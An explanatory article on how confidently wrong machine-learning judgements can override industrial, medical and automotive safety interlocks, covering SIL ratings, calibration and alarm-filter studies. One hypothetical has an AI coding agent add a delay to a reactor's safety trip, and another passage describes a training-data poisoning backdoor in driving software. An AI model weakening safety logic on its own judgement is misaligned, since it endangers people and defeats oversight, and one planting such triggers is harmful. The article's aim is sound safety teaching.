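# Confidently wrong safety judgements by AI components, and how to keep them from overriding safety interlocks

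## What are safety interlocks and learned components?

A safety interlock is a mechanism with fixed rules that forces a machine or plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Examples include a valve that closes above a certain pressure and a switch that stops a motor when someone opens the guard. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, rather than from rules a person wrote, as in a conventional program. Engineers use learned components to recognise pedestrians or detect faulty sensor readings, and their output is often a judgement that a situation is safe. Such a judgement can be plausible, confident and wrong. If the surrounding system lets a wrong judgement block an interlock, the protection fails when someone needs it, even though every part of the interlock still works.

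Interlocks belong to functional safety, a branch of engineering that is decades older than the current use of machine learning and has its own established vocabulary.

### Hazards, safe states and interlocks

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as gas under pressure or a spinning blade. Only some protections against a hazard are interlocks. A basic guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes standards for electrical equipment, gives the example of a motor that might overheat (IEC, 2004). Heat-resistant insulation protects the motor passively, while a thermal sensor that cuts the power protects it only if the sensor responds when the temperature rises. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as this sensor, operating correctly in response to its inputs.

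A safety function is one such job, that of reaching or keeping a safe state in response to one specific hazardous event. The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the interlock must cut power to the motor and apply the brake, so that the blade stops within one second. This description of the function is complete because it includes a quantity to measure, a limit, an action and a deadline. A training presentation from IEC (2022) gives a similar example for a pressure vessel, where a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. In hardware, a sensor takes the measurement, some logic compares it with the limit, and a valve or brake carries out the action, so the function fails if any of these parts fails.

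For the blade, the safe state is standing still without power. Designers like safe states of this kind because equipment can reach them on its own. If a spring closes a valve unless an electrical signal holds it open, a cut cable shuts the plant down safely. Other hazards need continued action to control them. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the examples of injecting an inhibitor into a chemical process and of emergency cooling, both of which depend on supplies that must keep working during the emergency. An aircraft in flight has no simple safe state, since it cannot just stop.

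HSE distinguishes between trips and interlocks. A trip acts once a process has left its safe limits, while an interlock, in the narrow sense, blocks a control action that might cause a hazard. People commonly call both interlocks. A trip also normally latches, which means the plant stays shut down until someone resets it.

### Why interlocks are simple and separate

A plant also has an ordinary control system, which continuously adjusts valves and heaters to keep production steady. HSE observes that companies install it mainly for economic reasons. A failed control loop can raise the pressure and cause the emergency that the interlock exists to stop. If the control system and the interlock share a sensor or a processor, a single fault can both cause the emergency and disable the protection against it.

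For example, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes a petrol tank in which operators use one gauge to decide when to stop filling, and the same gauge drives the high-level alarm. If the gauge sticks, the operators see a normal level and the alarm stays silent. The remedy is an automatic trip with its own level switch, higher up the tank. The IEC (2003) standard for the process industries requires companies to keep the control system separate and independent enough that the safety functions stay intact, unless they also build it to the safety standard. Data may pass between the control and safety systems only if the safety functions stay intact.

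HSE also advises designers to favour simple technology over complex. If a system has only a few switches and relays, an engineer can list every way each part can fail and work out what the whole system would then do. For programmable systems of any significant size, this is usually impossible, as IEC concedes in its guide, and so is testing all possible behaviour.

Because a pressure switch is simple, it responds to a high reading in the same way whatever the cause, so it will shut down a healthy plant if its sensor drifts upward. For the same reason, no explanation of the reading, however plausible, can change what the switch does.

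### How engineers rate an interlock

A demand is an occasion when the hazard is real and the interlock must act. Many interlocks go years without one. The natural measure of an interlock's quality is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not act when a demand occurs. Engineers sort these probabilities into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the bands from Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), an explainer from a testing company, and adds their reciprocals.

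| SIL | PFD | Average number of demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that face no more than one demand a year. For functions with more frequent demands, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) explains the difference with a car. An airbag that has silently failed harms nobody until there is a crash, so the accident rate depends on how often crashes happen and on the airbag's PFD. Steering is in use all the time, so its accident rate equals its failure rate. SIL 3 for a function like steering means between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The same four SIL labels are therefore used for two different quantities,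 which the paper says causes considerable confusion.

High ratings are rare in process plants. The same engineers found that, of the 300 functions on a typical offshore gas platform, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

A PFD also depends on how often staff test the interlock, because a failed interlock looks the same as a working one that is waiting for a demand. Staff discover the failure only through a test or when the interlock fails to respond to a demand. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and tests take place at intervals of T, the PFD is roughly λT/2, because a failure occurs on average halfway between two tests and so stays hidden for about half the interval.

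### Layers of protection in a reactor

In a chemical plant, a control system holds the pressure in a reactor vessel steady. If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm alerts an operator. If the operator does not fix the problem, a high-pressure trip shuts the plant down. Each of these is a protection layer, an independent mechanism that reduces the risk. The trip is needed only when the earlier layers have failed.

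Engineers place little trust in the earlier layers. Under IEC's process-industry standard, a company can claim only that an ordinary control system reduces risk by less than a factor of ten. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action about one time in ten, or one time in a hundred if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms and training.

Suppose that a real over-pressure gets past the control system and the operator about once in five years. The demand rate on the trip is then 0.2 a year. Without a trip, 0.2 a year is also the rate at which the vessel goes beyond its safe pressure. Now give the trip a PFD of 0.0005, which lies in the SIL 3 band:

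0.2 demands per year × 0.0005 = 0.0001 unprotected over-pressures per year

That is once in 10,000 years, so the trip has cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. IEC's presentation gives a similar example, in which a safety function that reduces the risk 80 times turns a fatal accident expected once in 10 years into one expected once in 800 years. In both cases only the frequency changes, and a vessel that does burst will burst just as violently as before.

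A PFD of 0.0005 is demanding but plausible. If a trip fails dangerously once in 500 years on average and staff test it every six months, the formula above gives a PFD of 0.5 / (2 × 500) = 0.0005. Six months also fits HSE's rule of thumb that the interval between tests should be about a tenth of the time between demands.

The multiplication is valid only if whatever causes the over-pressure does not also disable the trip, the way the stuck gauge disabled the alarm on the fuel tank. The 0.0005 must also cover everything that could stop the trip from acting. It accounts for the sensor, the logic and the valve, so anything else that can block the trip, such as a learned checker added later, needs its own failure probability.

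### What a learned component does

To build a learned component, developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how this works for object recognition. A person draws a box around every object in every training image and labels each box, but nobody writes a description of what a pedestrian looks like. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, says such functions are based less on a specification and more on the data that developers observed. The data are in effect the specification, but they are incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples,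 safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs have similar correct answers.

The simplest kind of learned component to picture is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For the reactor, the input might be the last ten minutes of pressure and temperature readings, and the classes might be "normal" and "over-pressure". From the readings the classifier computes a raw score for each class. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to one:

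pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

If the raw scores are 4 for "normal" and 0 for "over-pressure", the formula gives 54.6 / (54.6 + 1), or about 0.98, for "normal". The output is the class with the highest number and that number, here "normal, 0.98".

People call the 0.98 a confidence score, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 98 times in 100 when it gives this number. The formula turns any raw scores into fractions, even raw scores from a kind of input the developers never imagined. Developers have to measure separately how well the stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right, which is called calibration.

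The label "normal" becomes a safety judgement when other equipment or a person acts on it as if it meant "safe".

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A classifier of this kind can miss a hazard by outputting "normal" when the pressure is too high, or raise a false alarm by outputting "over-pressure" when the plant is fine. A false alarm that shuts the reactor down causes a spurious trip, which interrupts production and frustrates people. IEC classifies spurious trips of ordinary interlocks as "safe failures", but this category does not cover missed hazards.

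Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the alarm threshold. In the example, the score for "over-pressure" was about 0.02, so the alarm would not sound if the threshold were 0.5 but would sound if it were 0.01. The lower threshold catches more real over-pressures but also causes more false alarms. No threshold removes both errors unless the scores separate the two situations perfectly.

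Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging how often a component misses hazards. Suppose the reactor's over-pressure lasts for one hour in five years. A component that outputs "normal" every hour, whatever the readings, is right in 43,799 of 43,800 hours, so it is 99.998% accurate even though it misses every hazard. The figure to compare with an interlock's PFD is the share of real hazards that the component labels as normal, which is much harder to measure. Showing with 95% confidence, by observation alone, that this share is below 0.0005 would take about 6,000 independent real over-pressures without a miss, and this reactor has only one every five years.

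### When nothing is broken

Engineers have good ways to detect broken equipment. Many pressure sensors, for instance, send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A cut wire gives zero, which is outside that range, so the logic can treat it as a fault and shut the plant down.

Now suppose the pressure really is rising and the classifier outputs "normal, 0.98". This is the central case in the subject, because the output is wrong even though nothing is broken. The processor has run every instruction correctly and the memory is intact. The output arrives on time, in the right format and within the permitted range. The classifier gives the same output when the pressure is normal. A new computer running the same software would give the same output from the same readings.

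Safety engineers knew before machine learning that accidents can happen while every component works as specified. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook, adds that a learned model has no meaningful specification, so it may be unclear what "correct" means for it. The chapter advises treating every such model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system around its mistakes. It borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but any burst may happen at a higher pressure and be more violent. A thinner tank with a relief valve can be safer. Similarly, improving a model's accuracy makes mistakes rarer but doesn't reduce the harm from those that remain.

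That harm depends on whether the output can block the trip. If a wrong "normal" only appears on a screen, the trip still acts at its pressure limit and the vessel keeps its 2,000-fold protection. If the output can block the trip, a wrong "normal" leaves the vessel without a working trip on that occasion.

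## How can a wrong judgement override an interlock?

A learned component can override an interlock only by affecting something the interlock depends on, such as its sensor reading, its limit, its valve or the people who can switch it off. Sometimes an engineer has written this route into the interlock's logic, where anyone who reads the logic will find it. Often the route is hidden, because the learned component acts from outside and the interlock's logic stays the same. There are at least eight such routes, and they differ in who is likely to notice them.

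### The reactor's learned checker

In the reactor example, a real over-pressure reaches the trip once every five years. If faulty pressure transmitters also cause two spurious trips a year, ten of every eleven trips are false, and the plant's managers want fewer of them.

Engineers add a checker, a classifier like the earlier one, but it outputs either "real" or "sensor fault". If it outputs "sensor fault" with confidence above 0.95, the trip does not act, and a technician inspects the transmitter instead.

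The checker is usually right to cancel a trip. When a pressure transmitter fails, its reading jumps within a second while the temperature stays flat, so the checker outputs "sensor fault, 0.99" and the plant keeps running. But if a gas supply valve sticks open, the real pressure can jump almost as fast while the temperature has barely moved. Because these readings resemble the transmitter failures in the training data, the checker outputs "sensor fault, 0.98" and cancels the only trip the plant has needed in five years.

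Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, report that IEC's standard for safety software does not recommend AI for fault correction, which is close to what this checker does. The Bureau of Indian Standards puts AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety system at a different usage level from AI that only runs diagnostics. Part of the danger is that "Is this transmitter faulty?" sounds like a modest diagnostic question, even though the checker's answer determines whether the trip acts.

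### The model must agree before the trip acts

One way to connect the checker is to require its consent:

trip = (pressure above limit) AND (checker outputs "real")

*Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (Nahid, Ahad and Inoue, 2025) describes a similar system for alerts to nurses. Software flags residents' unusual movements on video, and fixed rules discard some of the alerts, for instance when the nurse is too far away. A large language model then gives each remaining alert a priority score, and the system ignores those with low scores.

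This override is explicit in the logic, as an AND. The AND also blocks the trip if the checker crashes, because a crashed checker never outputs "real". An engineer who tests the trip with the checker switched off would discover that problem at once. A wrong "sensor fault" is harder to discover because it appears only with certain readings.

### The model mutes or delays a trip

The checker in the reactor example has a slightly different connection:

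trip = (pressure above limit) AND NOT (checker outputs "sensor fault")

The trip still acts if this checker crashes, which is an improvement, but the two designs are no different when the checker is running and confidently wrong. Filters for heart monitors in intensive care work the same way. The monitor raises an alarm, and the filter silences it if the heart signals look like noise.

Delaying a trip is milder than cancelling it. The checker might hold the trip for 30 seconds while it collects more readings. This is harmless if the vessel can withstand the rising pressure for that long, but otherwise it has the same effect as cancelling the trip. In the care home, Nahid and colleagues' system calculates a delay for each alert and discards the alert if the wait would be too long.

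This route is also explicit, so operators could notice a cancelled trip in the event log if the designers log cancellations. But an operator who has read fifty correct "sensor fault" entries has little reason to question the next one.

### The model changes the limit or the operating mode

A wrong judgement can override an interlock if the model's output changes the stored limit, or a setting that selects among several limits. Suppose a reactor has a higher pressure limit during start-up, and a classifier decides which phase the plant is in. If it outputs "start-up" during normal production, the trip compares a correct pressure reading with a limit that is too high.

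Wellstar's *CalmWave’s pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms* describes AI software that analysed patient data in a cardiac intensive care unit and recommended alarm changes, which clinicians had to implement. A fully automatic version would remove that human check. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, mostly urges caution about AI in industrial control, but it also suggests that software safety thresholds can move from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. If the anomaly detector is a learned model, its output then replaces the fixed limit.

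This override doesn't appear in the log as a cancelled trip, because the pressure never passed the limit in force at the time. An engineer who compares the current limits with the approved list is most likely to notice it.

### The model supplies the measurement

An interlock with fixed rules may still rely on a number from a learned component. Suppose the reactor's pressure tapping keeps clogging, so engineers replace the direct reading with a learned estimate based on temperature and flow. The trip's logic is still a simple comparison, so a reviewer who checks only that logic will miss the change. But if the estimate is 6 bar when the true pressure is 14 bar, the trip will not activate.

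The care-home system can fail in the same way. Its rules about movement and distance are simple enough for a nurse to understand, but they rely on body positions that a neural network extracts from video.

This is probably the hardest of the eight routes to detect. The sensors, the comparison and the valve all work, and the log shows a normal pressure, so only somebody with an independent gauge would notice the problem.

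### The model wins a conflict of commands

The interlock and the learned component may both send commands to the same valve or brake, and a rule then decides which command takes effect. According to Hongqi's manual for its HS7 car, automatic emergency braking stops if someone presses the accelerator suddenly or turns the steering wheel fast. This makes sense with a human driver, who may need to accelerate out of danger. But a learned driving system that can send the same pedal and steering signals can also cancel emergency braking.

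The priority rule is explicit, but it was written with human drivers in mind, and the developers of the driving system may not realise that it also applies to their software. A log might show only that emergency braking started, so an investigator would have to examine the brakes themselves to find out that it stopped early.

### Engineers switch off the older mechanism

Two systems that can both brake a car may interfere with each other, and the easy solution is to disable one. Hongqi's emergency braking is inactive while automatic parking is on. Uber similarly kept the built-in emergency braking off while its own software was driving the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

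An AI system can be more selective about which existing functions it replaces. According to its *Integration with Stock Features* documentation, the open-source driving system openpilot replaces a car's own lane keeping and, on some models, its cruise control, but should leave automatic emergency braking in place.

A diagram of signals won't show this route, because the model sends no signal to the interlock. Engineers make the decision to disable the interlock explicitly, in a configuration file or a manual. The driver may not know about it, since a working interlock also does nothing noticeable until it is triggered.

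### A person bypasses the interlock on the model's advice

Most plants have some way to bypass a trip during maintenance. Suppose a reactor operator asks a language model about a rising pressure reading, and it answers that this type of transmitter often drifts upward in cold weather, so the operator turns the bypass key. The model has affected the trip through the operator, even though a review of the wiring would correctly show no connection between them.

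CISA warns that language models can invent plausible but false information for operators, and concludes that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The section on language models discusses why people accept such advice.

A shift supervisor should see the bypass on the panel or in the log, but won't see the advice that led to it unless someone also saves the conversation.

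### The model can write to the safety controller's program

Suppose an engineer asks an AI coding agent with write access to a reactor's safety controller to stop nuisance trips. The agent concludes that the short pressure peaks are noise and adds a 60-second delay to the trip. The nuisance trips stop, but the delay also applies when a pressure rise is real.

This is the only route by which a wrong judgement can remain after the model is no longer in use. The Bureau of Indian Standards has separate usage levels for AI that only helps to develop a safety system, where the finished system contains no learned component. The mistake remains as an ordinary line of code. Staff may miss it even when they test the trip, because a high reading held for two minutes still shuts the plant down, just later than it should. To find the mistake, they would have to time the response or compare the running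 program with the approved copy.

CISA expects more industrial devices to have AI features that modify control. It advises adding points at which a person must intervene when AI updates control logic, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Why engineers want fewer trips

Spurious trips do real damage, so there is a case for letting software cancel some trips. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) explains that spurious trips can be a side effect of the fail-safe design that shuts a plant down when a part fails or the power goes off.

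Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list harms that spurious shutdowns cause besides lost production. Shutdowns and restarts stress equipment, restarting is hazardous, and staff lose confidence in a system that keeps stopping for no reason. They also give examples of spurious actions that are themselves dangerous, such as an airbag inflating while someone is driving, or a valve closing on the outlet of a production separator (a vessel that separates oil, gas and water).

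Engineers had a remedy long before machine learning: install three sensors and shut down only if two agree. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading once in ten years (a rate λ of 0.1 a year) and takes a day to repair (a time τ of 1/365 of a year). If any one sensor can trip the plant, spurious trips occur at 3λ, or about once in three years. With two-out-of-three voting, one sensor must fail and then one of the other two must fail before the repair is complete:

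3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ ≈ 0.00016 a year

That is about one spurious trip every 6,000 years. The true rate will be higher, because some causes affect all three sensors together. If 5% of false readings have such a cause, they add 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 spurious trips a year, or one every 200 years, which is still a great improvement. However, the trip gives less protection than before, because it now tolerates only one dead sensor instead of two.

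Voting would remove most of the reactor's false trips without a learned checker, so the case for that checker is weak. A learned checker is easier to justify when every sensor is working correctly and the trip is still unnecessary. Lundteigen and Rausand mention fire detectors that respond to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. Adding two more detectors doesn't help if they all respond to the same flame, but a model that can tell welding from fire might.

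### What alarm filters remove

Hospitals have measured this trade-off in some detail, because experts can review recorded alarms one by one and label them true or false. Chromik (2022) reports that 72% to 99% of patient-monitoring alarms are false or clinically irrelevant. Staff come to rely on them less. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* found that nurses ignored beeping monitors, changed the alarm thresholds or turned the alarms off.

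The strongest argument for filtering alarms is that a filter that misses some true alarms may still be safer than an alarm that a tired nurse has switched off.

Clifford, Kella and colleagues (2016), in *False alarm reduction in critical care*, describe a 2015 competition to build filters that separate true heart-rhythm alarms from false ones. The organisers collected 1,250 recordings of critical alarms, and 38 teams entered programs. Some programs used fixed thresholds and others used learned classifiers. In the first test, each program had only the data up to the alarm, and a second test added the next 30 seconds. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports the winners' results. For comparison, *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* gives results for an earlier filter that checked heart alarms against blood pressure.

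Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, trained a neural network on alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. In their test, the network dismissed 459 of 536 false alarms but also 51 of 227 true ones.

| Filter | False alarms removed | True alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier blood-pressure check | 59.7% | 9.4% for ventricular tachycardia, 0% for other types |
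| 2015 winners, at the moment of the alarm | 88% | 8% |
| 2015 winners, with 30 more seconds | 80% | 1% |
| Khanolkar and colleagues, ventricular tachycardia only | 86% | 22% |

The table doesn't rank the filters, because the alarms differ and ventricular tachycardia seems to be an especially hard case. In the middle two rows, waiting 30 seconds cut the share of lost true alarms from 8% to 1%, so a filter's safety depends heavily on how long it can wait before the hazard causes harm.

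The results also depend on what the developers chose to optimise. Khanolkar and colleagues set their threshold to maximise the F1 score, which gives equal weight to catching true alarms and to being right when the model labels an alarm true. The 2015 competition penalised a suppressed true alarm five times as heavily as an accepted false one. A ratio of five to one may be far too low for a reactor, where a missed over-pressure could do much more harm than five unnecessary shutdowns.

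These error rates are very high by the standards required of interlocks. A trip that failed to act on 8% of demands would only just qualify for SIL 1, and one that failed on 22% would not qualify for any SIL.

These tests used recordings, and there is less evidence from filters in daily use. Nahid and colleagues ran their system for seven days with 28 residents and four nurses. It cut alerts to 27.5% of the original number, with a false negative rate of 2.3%. A week with 28 residents will include very few actual falls, so this is weak evidence about whether residents stayed protected. Wellstar's 58% covers only the unnecessary alarms that disappeared, so it doesn't show whether any necessary ones were lost too.

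Philips, which sells patient monitors, summarises a longer hospital study (Philips, 2026). Over three and a half years, the hospital customised its alarm logic and reorganised how staff respond. The alarm burden fell substantially, with no change in calls to the emergency team or transfers to intensive care. One step was to silence the alarms in patients' rooms while still notifying staff, which reduced noise for patients. A reactor trip leaves less room for that kind of compromise, because the reactor either shuts down or keeps running.

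## Why are learned models confidently wrong?

The reactor's checker cancels a trip only when its confidence is above 0.95. A model's confidence often doesn't drop when it is wrong, though engineers who set thresholds like this hope it will. According to the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". The way the confidence score is calculated explains part of this, and gaps in the training data explain much of the rest. Attackers or faulty memory can also cause confident errors.

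### How a gap between scores becomes confidence

When a classifier has only two classes, the softmax formula depends only on the gap g between their raw scores, and the confidence in the winning class is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

A gap of 1 between the two raw scores gives a confidence of 73%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The scores have no unit, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the evidence justifies a gap of 10.

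Training tends to widen the gaps. Developers usually train a classifier by minimising a penalty, −ln p, where p is the fraction the classifier gives to the right class. The penalty is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so training can keep reducing it by widening the gap on examples that the classifier already gets right. The classifier then also produces wider gaps on new inputs, including those it gets wrong.

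### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network classifier becomes more confident as its inputs become less like the training data, when ideally it would become less so. The proof covers networks made of ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

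Each ReLU is a straight line with one bend. A network of them divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the scores change linearly with α, and the gap between the top two grows without limit.

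Suppose that in this last region the score for "normal" is 0.4α + 1 and the score for "over-pressure" is 0.1α + 2. The gap is then 0.3α − 1:

| α | Gap | Confidence in "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 40 | 11 | 99.998% |

The confidence approaches 100% even though the input has only become stranger. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, only makes this happen at a larger α. If the constant is 5, the confidence at α = 40 falls to 90%, but by α = 200 it is above 99.99% again.

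The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel brightness is limited. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped it to the permitted brightness range. Confidence still exceeded 95% on 98.7% to 99.9% of these meaningless images, depending on the network. In a less contrived test, a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object averaged 95% confidence on new photographs of those objects and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

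The same researchers partly remedied this by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on them. For the ten-object network, the share of clipped noise images with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not drop. But for a network trained on house numbers, the share fell only to about half.

### Are newer networks still overconfident?

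The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a model's outputs into bins by confidence. In each bin b they compare the average confidence with the share of outputs that were right, and then they average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 100 outputs with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 300 outputs with confidence 0.6, of which 180 are right. Accuracy is 0.1 below confidence in the first bin and equal to it in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is (100/400) × 0.1 = 0.025.

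For years, studies found that neural networks were overconfident even on familiar kinds of data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) retested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that newer networks were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images but underconfident, with a fairly large ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016.

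This improvement is less reassuring for safety than it sounds, because confidence rose relative to accuracy in every type of network when the researchers degraded the photographs with effects such as fog and blur. The newer networks had been underconfident on clean images, so most ended up about right or slightly overconfident. Recalibrating on clean images removes the underconfidence that offset this rise. On the most severely degraded images, the ECE of EVA, another newer network, was 0.034 worse with temperature scaling than without it.

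The improvement also seems to depend on huge amounts of similar training data. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to medical images, which are much scarcer, the older pattern returned and calibration got worse as accuracy fell. A reactor classifier is probably closer to the medical case. Driving systems have more data, but *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions around a car and found that their confidence was too high until the researchers recalibrated it.

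### How good average calibration hides a rare hazard

Suppose that, across many similar reactors, the checker outputs "sensor fault, 0.99" 1,000 times. In 990 of these cases, a transmitter had failed and the gas supply valve had not moved in the last minute. In the other ten, the valve had opened within the last minute and the high pressure was real.

| Gas supply valve | Occasions | Confidence | Correct | Difference |
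|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not moved | 990 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| Had just opened | 10 | 99% | 0% | 99 points |
| All occasions | 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The checker's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated by this measure. But it is wrong every time the valve has just opened, and each of those errors cancels a necessary trip.

*Socrates Loss* (2026) explains that large classes can overshadow rare ones in the ECE, and describes a common refinement that calculates the error for each class separately before averaging. The checker's class-wise error is still zero, because it gives "real" a probability of 0.01 and the pressure was real on ten occasions in 1,000. The problem becomes visible only if someone thinks to split the results by valve position.

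A model can have a low ECE without being useful. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats. A model that outputs "cat, 0.7" for every picture has an ECE of zero. Similarly, the reactor component that outputs "normal" every hour would be perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence matched its 99.998% accuracy.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for this effect in models that detect 25 medical conditions in intensive care patients. Their main model had an average ECE of 2.08%, but its ECE was 49.20% among patients who had the condition and 8.86% among those who did not. This comparison overstates the problem because it groups patients by the true answer. If a model gives ten similar patients a 10% risk and one of them has the condition, the model is perfectly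 calibrated, but its measured error for that patient is 90 percentage points.

Their test of referral is more informative. Hospitals might let a model refer its least certain cases to a doctor, so that it should keep only the cases it handles well. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher risk to a patient with the condition than to one without it. This figure was 74% for all patients but averaged 71% as the model referred more and more cases, so referral made the remaining outputs slightly worse. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the figure after referral to 76%, but it also more than doubled the average ECE. The results varied a lot between conditions, but they are a reason not to choose a model by its average calibration.

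### When conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured the effect of such shifts on a camera-based object detector, YOLOv8x. The detector draws boxes around possible objects, gives each box a score, and discards boxes that score below a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that kept misses on clear days to 20% of objects. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

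Lowering the threshold brought the misses at night back down to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No braking system could act on that many, so designers would have to accept the misses. The researchers add that a miss "leaves no trace at run time", because a discarded box looks the same as an empty road.

Separate thresholds for each kind of weather worked better on a set of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. They kept misses below 20% with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, while a single threshold missed 25.1% of objects in fog. But the system must then identify the weather, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably detect fog from the camera alone.

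A component that checks for safe conditions can make the same kind of error as the component it is meant to protect. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. Even when the hardware and software have no faults, the perception software can misclassify an unsuitable road as suitable, and the driver may then let go when the car needs steering.

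Weather is only one kind of shift. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that has to detect people in winter clothes, and of a truck lying on its side. Cleaning up the image doesn't help here, because it is already clear. The paper also describes inputs outside all the model's classes, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a system with no class for dogs. Softmax still divides its fractions among the model's classes, so every possible answer is wrong.

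Industrial equipment changes too. The Bureau of Indian Standards mentions replacing a sensor with a variant that has a different bias voltage, which shifts every reading. The same reading can also come to mean something different. For instance, a model may learn how close a worker can safely stand to a machine, and then the company speeds the machine up. The old distance is no longer safe, but nothing in the model's input shows the change.

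Developers can recalibrate a model for new conditions if they have labelled examples from those conditions. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that recalibration is difficult without them, because methods such as temperature scaling assume that the tuning examples resemble those in use. It adds that miscalibration can differ by class, object size and region, so one correction may not suit all of them.

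Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and that models also fail on familiar ones. Even the best ImageNet models they cite get about 9% of ordinary test images wrong.

### Shortcuts

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no dependable connection to it. Suppose every real over-pressure in the checker's training data came from a runaway reaction, which also heats the vessel. The rule "flat temperature means sensor fault" would then fit all the training data and pass any test on data from the same years. It would fail only when the pressure had another cause, such as a gas valve that sticks open.

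Sabotaging a small share of the training images can teach a model such a rule. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested this on driving software that learns to imitate recorded driving. The researchers added a small red patch to 2.31% of the training images, choosing only images in which the correct action was to accelerate, and left the recorded actions unchanged. Afterwards, they could make the software accelerate almost every time by showing it the patch. Every recorded action was still correct, so a reviewer who checked those actions would have found nothing wrong.

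A model could learn a similar rule without an attacker, from something such as a label that technicians stick on faulty transmitters or a maintenance flag that someone always sets before a test. Developers can look for features that should stay the same across conditions. For example, Ferreira and colleagues suggest detecting faces instead of whole bodies to handle pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes.

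### Real accidents are scarce

Hazards are rare in the training data because they are rare in the plant. The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that adding more ordinary observations can steer a model away from less frequent but real behaviour.

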